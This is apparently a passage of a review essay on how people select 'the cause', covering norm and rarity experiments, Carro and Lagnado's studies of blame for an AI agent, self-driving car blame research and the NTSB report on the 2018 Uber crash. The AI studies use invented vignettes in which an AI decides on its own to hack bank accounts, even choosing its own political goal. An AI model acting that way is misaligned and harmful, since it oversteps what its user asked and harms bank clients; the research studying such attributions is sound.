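| Either enough | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

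If the fire needed both lightning and dry leaves, lightning scores highly because people mostly imagine days without it, and on those days there is no fire. The leaves score poorly because people mostly imagine days with them, and most of those days have no lightning and so no fire. If either is enough, a factor scores only when people imagine it present, so the leaves score higher because people imagine them far more often.

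In the conjunctive case, the formula for the strength of C simplifies to 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). Swapping the letters gives the strength of A. Subtracting the strength of A from the strength of C leaves P(A) − P(C), so the rarer factor is always stronger, by the difference in probability. For the forest, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

The formula also fits the coin and dice. The coin has a probability of 0.5. If Alex needs both the coin and more than 2 on the dice to win, the coin's strength is about 0.99, and if he needs more than 11 it is about 0.51. If either the coin or the dice is enough to win, the coin's strength is 0.5 whatever he needs on the dice, which matches the finding that the dice then make no difference.

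An older and simpler measure takes the probability of the effect when the factor is present and subtracts its probability when the factor is absent. It ranks lightning and leaves in the same order, giving lightning 0.9 and leaves 0.1 when both are needed, and the reverse when either is enough. But by this measure the strength of the lightning depends only on how often the leaves are dry. Billy's rating should therefore be the same whether or not he breaks a rule, whereas in the experiments it changed. Icard and colleagues report that no existing measure they examined fitted more than two of the three patterns known before their experiments.

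Applying the formula to the pens requires another assumption. The professor's act was forbidden but common, so its frequency alone would not lower its P. Icard and colleagues assume that P reflects how readily people imagine something, and that people imagine an act less readily if it is either rare or wrong. Because they leave open how the two combine, the formula predicts that people will rate the professor above the assistant but gives no numbers. The experiments also tested only the ratings that the formula predicts, not whether people arrive at them by imagining one situation after another.

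### Why a broken rule changes the verdict

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, had already proposed that norms affect causal judgements by affecting which alternatives people consider. Readers of the pen story can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, which would have left the receptionist a pen. They may never imagine the assistant leaving the pens alone, since the assistant was entitled to one. Some direct evidence supports this proposal. People asked how things might have gone differently tend to mention possibilities that are common or morally good, and they rate an alternative as more worth considering if it conforms to the rules.

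On its own, this proposal doesn't obviously explain abnormal deflation, because when either act is enough for the outcome, the outcome would still occur without one of them. Icard and colleagues describe their formula as one way of working out the same general approach, and its sufficiency term accounts for deflation.

The psychologist Mark Alicke gives a different explanation. He thinks that people quickly decide whom they want to blame, then exaggerate that person's control over events and so their causal role. In his 1992 study, as described in the magazine The Psychologist, people judged a speeding driver to be more of a cause of an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide a present.

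That result is hard to explain with the proposal about alternatives, because the driver's reason for speeding made no difference to how the accident happened, and he broke the same speed limit either way. However, Bebb and Beebee note that in one of the 1992 studies Alicke asked participants to complete a sentence about "the primary cause" of the accident. A participant could answer "the driver" because he most deserves a mention, without thinking that the other factors were any less causal.

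Abnormal deflation is harder for Alicke to explain. If wanting to blame Billy makes people exaggerate his causal role, they should also exaggerate it when either person alone could have triggered the detector, but in that case they rated him as less of a cause when he broke the rule. Unlikely dice rolls also affect people's causal judgements, even though nobody blames dice. The philosopher David Rose has tried to explain this by arguing that people half-consciously treat nature as an agent. He found that beliefs such as "the Earth is alive" affected causal judgements about non-living things. But his account would still leave deflation unexplained.

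Knobe argues more generally that tests of the blame explanation have produced evidence against it. In one of his main examples, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotional response gave the same answers as other people. But they were judging whether a company chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, so the study bears only indirectly on causation. Blame may also be one influence among several. In the experiments on Billy, breaking a rule raised his rating less in the one conjunctive story with a good outcome, where a car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

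Other researchers think participants are answering a different question from the one philosophers suppose. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) argue in *Two types of typicality* that "caused", as ordinary people use it, means something close to "is responsible for". Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think causation itself does not depend on norms, but that people who read a story about rule-breaking take "Who caused it?" as a question about who is accountable.

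Samland and Waldmann tested this with a story about a gardener named Tom, who has two insecticides, X and Y. He has read that the two together can kill plants, so he forbids his assistants to use Y. Alex uses X, but Benni keeps using Y, and some plants dry up. One group of participants read that Alex and Benni had both sprayed the bed. The other group saw slides from which they could work out what the chemicals did. There were ten slides each of untreated plants, plants with X, plants with Y and plants with both, and only the plants with both had dried up. People who read the description rated Benni higher than Alex as a cause, but people who learned from the slides gave the two ratings that did not differ significantly.

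If this result is reliable, the effect of a broken rule may depend partly on reading about the situation rather than observing it. The effect of an event's rarity doesn't seem to depend on this. Woodward discusses experiments from 2020 in which Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard showed people animations of two balls, A and B, rolling towards a third. Blockers stopped one of the two more often than the other. When both got through and both were needed to push the third ball through a gate, people overwhelmingly chose the ball that was usually blocked as the explanation. When either was enough, they chose the ball that usually got through. The animations contained no people or rules, so nobody could have taken the question to be about accountability.

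It seems best for now to conclude that more than one process produces these effects. Icard and colleagues allow for this and say that blame may explain some of the effects. But neither blame nor accountability seems to explain deflation or the behaviour of the balls.

### What selecting causes might be good for

The explanations above describe the psychology of choosing causes, but Woodward also asks what purpose choosing them this way could serve. One popular answer is that people name the factor that would be the best target for an intervention, meaning an action that introduces or removes the factor. This goes further than Collingwood's idea that a cause is something we can control, because it also predicts which of several controllable factors people will name.

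If we want a fire, we need a lit match and dry leaves. The leaves are nearly always there, so it makes sense to bring a match. If either of two diseases is enough to kill a patient, and one is common and the other rare, it makes sense to work on the common one to prevent future deaths. So it is best to intervene on the rare factor when both are needed and on the common factor when either is enough, which matches the experiments.

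This works only if we choose the goal to suit the case. Someone who wants to prevent fires could equally well remove the match or the leaves, and someone who wants to cause deaths could use either disease. Defenders of the idea reply that the favoured factor is never the worse target and is sometimes the better one. Woodward adds that a rare factor isn't always easy to change. Lightning is rare, for example, but we can't produce it at will. Accounts of this kind are usually based only on how often each factor occurs.

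Woodward also defends a proposal by the psychologist Patricia Cheng that people treat the choice as a diagnosis. If a patient's symptoms could come from either of two diseases, and the doctor doesn't know which, the sensible guess is the more common one. This would explain deflation, though it requires people to reason as if they didn't know that both diseases were present. For the conjunctive case, Cheng suggests that people consider why there might have been *no* fire. The absence of either factor would explain that, and the match is the one that is usually absent.

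Gerstenberg and Icard also showed animations in which two balls were both needed to move a third, but both were blocked, so the third never moved. Blocking either ball was enough to keep the third still, so the case looks disjunctive, and the formula predicts that people will name the ball that was usually blocked. Instead, they chose each ball half the time. The intervention account has the same problem if we assume that people want to prevent what happened. Woodward points out that they might want to reproduce it. Blocking either ball would do that, so an even split makes sense. But that assumption would also predict an even split in the ordinary disjunctive case, where both balls got through and people preferred the one that usually does.

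### Three urns

With only two factors, it is hard to tell theories apart. Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas (2023) used three, in experiments that Woodward reports. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which one is coloured in the first urn, ten in the second and nineteen in the third. The player draws a coloured ball from every urn and wins.

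People gave the highest rating to the draw from the second urn, so neither "name the rarest" nor "name the most common" predicts their answers. Their rating is reasonable because about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) the first ball is not coloured and the third is, so the second ball decides the game.

In the other version, the ball from the third urn is black, and the player wins with coloured balls from the first and second urns. People now rated the draw from the first urn higher. If they had ignored the colour of the third ball, they should still have favoured the second urn. Quillien and Lucas explain both results with a model in which people repeatedly imagine alternatives. One number in the model represents how much weight people give to the actual circumstances compared with the alternatives.

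Woodward thinks we don't need this number. In the first version, the most likely way to win is with coloured balls from the second and third urns, and the draw from the second urn is the less likely of the two. In the other version, the black ball did not help the player win, so we can ignore it. The player needed both of the other draws, and the one from the first urn was less likely.

Woodward says that the 2017 formula gives the same answers, but in the first version this depends on how we check necessity. If we hold the other two draws at their actual results, no single draw was necessary, and the formula gives the three urns strengths of about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.50, which puts the third urn slightly above the second. If we let the other two draws vary as they normally would, the strengths are about 0.55, 0.95 and 0.55, which puts the second urn well above the others. Icard and colleagues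 left open how to check necessity in more complicated cases, and the experiment may help to settle that question.

### Whether a rule can change what caused what

Bebb and Beebee's worry about the gardener and the Queen also applies to the pens. If the department had allowed professors but not assistants to take pens, and the same two people had taken the same two pens, most people would presumably have named the assistant as the cause. If people are right in both cases, what caused the receptionist's problem depends on an office rule. But many philosophers hold that causation is a natural relation, independent of our interests and conventions.

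Bebb and Beebee describe two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to say that people's judgements are mistaken, but psychology can't easily settle whether they are. Hitchcock and Knobe think it makes sense to favour normal alternatives, because this directs our attention to the abnormal things that are worth changing. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept the same account of how people think, but regard the preference for normal alternatives as a bias, because relying on whatever comes easily to mind also leads people to misjudge probabilities.

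On the other view, people believe that both acts were causes but hesitate to say so, because "the assistant caused the problem" suggests that the assistant did something wrong. Harding and colleagues give this kind of view some support by arguing that the effects of norms emerge from a general model of how speakers choose helpful explanations.

Experiments give mixed evidence on the claim that people are merely being tactful. In Knobe and Fraser's second study, it would have been out of place for a character to mention the rule-breaker. Participants thought it appropriate for him to name the person who had kept the rules, but thought he actually believed the rule-breaker was the cause. Bebb and Beebee concede that this result is unfavourable to the claim, but note that the study was very small. In a larger study that also challenged the claim, Clarke and colleagues told some participants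 that a car collision had many causes. This made no difference to how strongly the breaking of a rule affected their answers. Even so, 38% agreed at least slightly that Greta, a driver who had obeyed the traffic lights, was one of the causes.

The wording of the question may matter a lot. Wesley Buckwalter told people about a computer that deleted some emails because two people were logged on, one of them against the rules. They could answer that this happened because the rule-breaker logged on, because the other person did, or because both did. More than 90% chose "both". This suggests most people recognise the contribution of the person who did nothing wrong, at least when the question lets them say so.

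Woodward's reply about different causal questions also applies here. The worry depends on our having a single concept of causation, which norms either affect or don't. On his view, selecting a cause is only one of several kinds of causal judgement, and some of the others don't depend on what is normal. For example, how often people swallow a poison makes no difference to whether it killed a particular person, or to how deadly it is. Cheng asks people how strong a cause is in this last sense when asking how likely a factor is to produce an effect if nothing else is there to produce it. We need such judgements to apply what we learn in one place to another where the same factor is rarer or more common. So the effect of norms on our choice of "the cause" is no reason to think that they affect every causal claim.

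This seems right for the pens. Both acts contributed to the shortage, whatever the rule was. A different rule would change which act people single out, which is hardly surprising if they are interested in who should have behaved differently.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, make a similar separation mathematically. They represent what depends on what with a set of equations, and separately rank situations from more to less normal. Two people can then accept the same equations but name different causes because they rank the situations differently. In one of their examples, a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers during a hot, dry spell, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them or if the weather had been different, but philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's failure was a cause of their death.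 The two sides differ over how far we should expect neighbours to water each other's flowers, so measuring the rainfall more carefully would not help them agree. Halpern and Hitchcock leave it to others to decide which considerations *should* affect the ranking.

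## An AI agent steals money and people judge who caused it

The pen experiments compared one person with another. An AI agent can carry out tasks, such as moving money between accounts, as well as answer questions. Because it is neither a person nor an ordinary tool, people may not judge its part in a harm the way they would judge a professor's. Carro and Lagnado (2026) examined this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using five studies built around one imaginary theft.

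### A request for quick money

In the basic story, investigators confirm that a widely used AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. A user named Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly". He did not mention banks or crime, and the AI decided by itself that hacking accounts was the best way to do it.

Carro and Lagnado recruited participants in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one version of the story and rated every party in it from 0 to 100 on four questions:

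- how far the party caused the outcome
- how much blame it deserved
- how far it could have foreseen the outcome
- how likely the outcome would have been without its contribution

The last question is a graded but-for test, where a low rating means the contribution mattered a lot. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

In the first study, 50 people rated the AI 80.4 on average as a cause of the theft, and Henry 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the theft (67.9 against 38.1). They thought the theft would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Henry (38.3).

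Several explanations fit this result. The AI acted last, so it was closest to the loss. It broke the law, while Henry made a harmless request, so the norm effect would raise the AI's rating. It also deliberately chose to steal. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of responses mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm. But all of these factors pointed to the AI as the cause, so the study could not separate their effects.

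### Who chose the theft

The second study had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. In one, Henry is a malicious user who orders the AI to get money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. Another is the basic story. In the last, Henry only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would bring influence and hacks the accounts without any request from him. The version with the order is a case of misuse, and the other two are cases of misalignment. These are the average ratings for cause:

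| Version | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the theft | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses theft | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the theft | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Nearness to the outcome can't explain the top row. The AI did the hacking in every version, and when Henry ordered the theft they both broke the law, so if people judged by nearness, they should have seen the AI as more of a cause than Henry. In an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, in which both parties were people, participants generally treated the one who carried out the act as the cause, not the one who instigated it.

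Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference. A human accomplice can refuse an order, but people may see an AI that follows one as closer to a tool in Henry's hands.

If so, the effect of autonomy doesn't seem to increase steadily with its degree. The AI had much more autonomy when it chose its own goal, yet neither rating changed significantly between the second and third rows. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a steadier shift among 300 people who read about a legal decision in which the AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. On a seven-point scale, the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

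The two studies may be compatible because one decision in the theft mattered most. Once the AI had decided to steal, it made little difference who had first wanted the money.

Henry still scored 48 in the last version, although all he did was talk about his campaign. People probably tend to give middling answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings are better for comparing the parties than for telling whether people would call Henry "the cause".

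### The same part played by a person and by an AI

In the third study, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI now gives the instruction, and Henry does the hacking without help. In one version the AI tells him to infiltrate the bank, and in the other it tells him only to generate money quickly. Combining the results with those of the second study shows how people rated a human and an AI for the same part in the theft:

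| Part in the theft | Played by Henry | Played by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the theft | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the order | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asking only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Choosing theft and carrying it out | 92.7 | 79.5 |

People rated Henry higher than the AI for every part, and all four differences were significant. When the instruction was to rob the bank, they also rated him higher than the AI whether he gave the order or obeyed it. When the instruction was only to make money, they gave the higher rating to whichever of the two chose to steal.

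Hart and Honoré gave deliberate human acts a special status, so they would have expected people to pick the human as the cause. Carro and Lagnado again suggest autonomy as the explanation, since a person can decide to rob a bank without being prompted by a machine. The but-for ratings give this some support. When Henry chose the theft, participants thought it would have been about twice as likely without the AI (46.3) as without him (22.6).

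However, the swapped story is harder to believe, because the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign and instructs a man to raise it. Some participants may have doubted that an AI could want this, which would lower the AI's rating for a reason unrelated to autonomy.

### A careless developer and an AI in two parts

The fourth study returned to the original roles and added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry orders the theft, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the theft, the developer had not tested the AI enough to anticipate the problem, and Henry left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

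The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components. A language model interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. Each study had about 160 participants, and these were the ratings for cause, next to those from the second study:

| Version | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Henry orders the theft** | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
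| With a developer | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| With the AI in two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (model), 56.7 (tool) | |
| **The AI chooses the theft** | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| With a developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| With the AI in two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (tool) | |

People rated the developer about as high as Henry when he ordered the theft and about as high as the AI when the AI chose to steal, even though the developer was among the parties furthest from the theft. These participants readily found a human party to hold responsible, although some scholars worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is answerable for what an autonomous system does.

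Adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 50.9 to 38.1 when the AI chose the theft, even though the story now gave him a fault of his own. This resembles the motion-detector story, in which people rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy broke a rule. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human affects how people judge the humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for that is weak, because the AI's rating also fell, by about six points, and the statistical test found no significant difference between the two falls. The researchers also recruited the groups separately, with average ages of about 38 and 46. When Henry ordered the theft, his rating didn't fall.

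Describing the AI in two parts had a larger effect. Henry's rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the AI did the same thing as before and nobody new had broken a rule. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parts they read about, which leaves less for Henry. They compare this with disjunctive cases, but the comparison seems poor because neither the model nor the tool could have robbed the bank alone. Perhaps the longer description of the AI drew attention away from Henry.

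Nearness seems to matter again when both parties are machines. People rated the tool higher than the language model that had planned the theft, and the difference was significant when the AI had chosen to steal. Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7 when they divided it into a language model and a tool, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool scored 78.4, nearly the same as the undivided AI.

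Causal ratings didn't simply follow the but-for test either. When Henry ordered the theft and the story included a developer, people put the chance that the theft would have happened without him at 58.8, and without the AI at 23.8. They thought the AI made more difference, yet they rated it far below Henry as a cause. Perhaps they assumed that another criminal would have asked the AI to do it, since they had read that it could attack banks. Henry would then be in the same position as the gang members in Mackie's example.

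Participants could rate only the parties the researchers listed. The researchers didn't ask how much the theft was caused by the bank's security flaws, which made the hack possible, or by the competition that had hurried the developer. Officials who report on a real disaster also choose which parties their readers hear about, and the fall in Henry's rating suggests that describing one party in more detail can make people see another as less of a cause.

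### Blame for cars that drive themselves

Researchers have compared blame for humans and machines longer in studies of automated vehicles, and their results conflict. Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about stories in which a pedestrian dies and the car has two drivers, one in charge and the other ready to take over. When one driver was on a safe course and the other wrongly swerved, people held the one who swerved responsible, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the standby driver failed to correct it, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility.

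The machine's rating depended on its partner. As the main driver, it scored 57.2 with a human on standby and 68 with another machine, although it did the same thing both times. The gap between human and machine also varied, and was under 3 points in the largest of the five studies, which had 2,000 people.

An earlier draft, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), compared this pattern with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked for a truck, but much of the press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence of this. The draft presented the coverage as a sign that the results hold outside the laboratory, although a single crash is weak evidence.

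Other studies found the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people reading about a partly automated car were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. In Franklin, Awad and Lagnado's *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), separate groups read about the same mistakes made by either a human driver or a driverless car. Those who read about the driverless car gave it higher ratings for both blame and causation than the others gave the human driver.

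Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the stories. In the experiment that the Society for Risk Analysis describes, either the human or the system was solely responsible, whereas Awad and Levine found their large gap when both had failed. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) adds that the same experiment called the system's failure a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness", which may have affected the answers.

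Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that people judge human drivers and automated cars by what they think each can do. Their 206 participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver in five of six situations. Participants blamed the human driver more in the sixth, an accident involving a stopped bus. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced this to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the accident.

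Blame also depends on how much people are told. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, gave 2,647 people a vague account of a crash between two cars. At first they blamed a self-driving car slightly more than a human taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8). The difference disappeared once they had read about the driver's intentions, foresight, ability and efforts to avoid the crash. But they blamed the company behind the self-driving car far more than the taxi driver's company (68.4 against 34.8).

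The car results agree fairly well with the theft results once the differences between the studies' stories are taken into account. If only one party goes wrong, people mostly single out that party, as they did when the AI chose to steal. If both go wrong, people tend to judge the human more harshly, as they did when Henry gave the order. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is a partial exception. In its three studies, with 628 participants, people blamed whichever party broke a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was human or machine. The more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, which fits the idea that holding one party responsible in Carro and Lagnado's stories reduced the responsibility people assigned to the other.

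The car studies give less support to the idea that people judge by control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed the driver even though they accepted that the driver had become less able to intervene. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold users of driverless cars responsible because they expect users to foresee the consequences of using one, not because they think users control the driving. Carro and Lagnado did not measure perceived control, so their explanation of Henry's high ratings remains a conjecture.

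In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through an intersection and killed a pedestrian, and neither the driver nor the software braked. A federal jury found Tesla partly liable in August 2025, as FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* reports. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the jury assigned 67% of the liability to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver had admitted taking his eyes off the road, so the jury may simply have been weighing the evidence.

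### From a theft to a catastrophe

Carro and Lagnado's participants lived in two rich countries, read invented stories and had no personal stake in their answers. The facts were not in dispute, because participants read at the start that investigators had confirmed that an AI hacked the bank, and they also learned who had asked for what. After a real disaster, people would hear conflicting accounts, some from companies trying to avoid liability. Stojilović and colleagues' results suggest that early reactions could differ from later ones.

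Nobody died in the story, and there is little evidence on how severity affects blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people read about crashes of high or low severity. Severity did not change how they blamed different types of vehicle, but they blamed the government more for the severe crashes. Stojilović and colleagues cite another study in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, particularly when the outcome was worse. Both results are weak evidence of how people would assign blame for an event that kills thousands and leaves the survivors afraid of another.

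The studies support a few conditional predictions about whom people would name first as the cause. If somebody ordered an AI to cause a catastrophe, most people would probably name that person ahead of the AI. If the AI chose the harmful means, they would probably name the AI, and also its developer if they heard about missing safety tests. The size of any gap is much harder to predict. Franklin and colleagues argue that even small gaps could matter, because journalists share them and people tend to adopt the majority view of those around them. Their experiments did not test this.

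A high causal rating for an AI also doesn't show what people want done about it. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people disagree about whether blaming a machine is appropriate at all. An AI can't pay compensation, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Courts are already hearing lawsuits over chatbots, so such opinions could soon affect verdicts.

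*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people can escape some blame by delegating a decision to a machine, and it warns that companies could exploit this when their algorithms fail. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study did not escape blame, but participants had read exactly what the developer did wrong, which the public might not know after a real disaster.

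## The fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018 and its official probable cause

Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a fictional theft, whereas official investigators spend months on real accidents. In the United States, federal law requires one agency to determine the probable cause of such accidents.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings twenty months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

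### What the car detected

The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The investigators reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
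| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
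| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As a result, it kept treating Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who meant to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding when avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg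 at 39 mph.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to either system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, reached a similar result on a test track with a motorised dummy.

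### The people and institutions around the car

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down toward where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site.

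Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel but seldom checked for it. Supervisors reviewed camera footage mostly when somebody had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that they had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

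Herzberg was crossing at night, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross there, but its X-shaped pattern of red bricks looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person on board, or to explain how they would keep that person attentive. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had issued only voluntary guidance.

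### What the Board named as the cause

The Board voted 3–0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her. It then listed contributing factors in two groups:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The Board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
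- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of the accidents it investigates. In criminal law, "probable cause" instead means the grounds police need for an arrest or search. The term also differs from "proximate cause," which is used to assign legal liability. In its report on the crash, the Board did not explain how it decides which factor is the probable cause and which merely contributed.

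The Board's purpose is to prevent accidents. Under federal regulations its investigations are "not conducted for the purpose of determining the rights or liabilities of any person", and a statute bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. "Probable cause" therefore does not mean "the party at fault", though it is easy to misread it that way.

The Board aims to prevent accidents, but it addressed none of its six recommendations to Vasquez, whose inattention it named as the probable cause, or to other operators. Two went to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. NHTSA and the association, which together received half of the recommendations, are not named in the probable-cause statement.

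Some of this has an innocent explanation. Vasquez no longer worked for Uber, and recommending that she watch the road would have prevented very little. Uber had already put two people back in each car and installed cameras that sound an alert when the operator looks away, so the Board had less left to recommend to the company. The Board did address inattention, but it treated the problem as something companies and regulators should control, because it wanted states to make developers submit a plan for managing inattention. On Kronfeldner's view that people single out the factors they want somebody to change, the absence of a review process for testing would be a better candidate for "the cause" than Vasquez's phone.

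### Running the but-for test

The investigators' evidence allows a rough but-for test of each factor:

| Factor | Place in the Board's statement | Would the crash have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez looking at her phone | Probable cause | Probably not, because she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react |
| Uber switching off Volvo's braking | Part of Uber's contribution | Probably not, on the simulations |
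| Uber using one operator instead of two | Part of Uber's contribution | Perhaps not, since a second person might have seen Herzberg or discouraged the phone |
| Herzberg crossing at that place and time | Further contributing factor | No |
| Arizona's lack of review | Further contributing factor | Unclear |
| Lack of federal requirements | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The test doesn't reproduce the Board's ranking. Herzberg's crossing passes most certainly, but the Board put it in its last group. Vasquez's distraction and the disabled braking both very probably pass, and the investigators had no evidence for ranking one above the other. We can't settle whether the institutional factors pass, because nobody knows what conditions Arizona would have set or whether Uber would have met them. Pennsylvania, which wrote its guidance after the crash, asks companies testing above 25 mph to use either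 a second operator or one with enhanced training. A similar rule in Arizona might have saved Herzberg.

On Mackie's analysis, the pedestrian's crossing, the software's failure to predict it, the disabled braking and the distracted operator were all parts of a single sufficient condition for the crash, so the analysis doesn't rank them.

Norms explain the ranking somewhat better. Vasquez broke her employer's rule and Arizona's law against watching a screen while driving, but Herzberg also broke the law. Vasquez's role may have influenced the Board as well as the rules, since it was her job to prevent the collision and she was the last person with a realistic chance to do so.

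How abnormal Vasquez's behaviour was depends on the kind of norm. Like the professor who took a pen, she did something that was forbidden but not very surprising. The Board called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

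The human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He agrees with the Board that repeating a route without incident inevitably erodes vigilance, and finds it inexplicable that the Board then named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. He also thinks the term "automation complacency" is misleading because it places the fault in the operator's head. His conclusion is too strong if it implies that Vasquez could not help being inattentive, because even if operators inevitably lose some vigilance, she did not have to stream a television show.

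### The moral crumple zone

Criminal prosecutors also singled out Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In September 2020 prosecutors announced a charge of negligent homicide against Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

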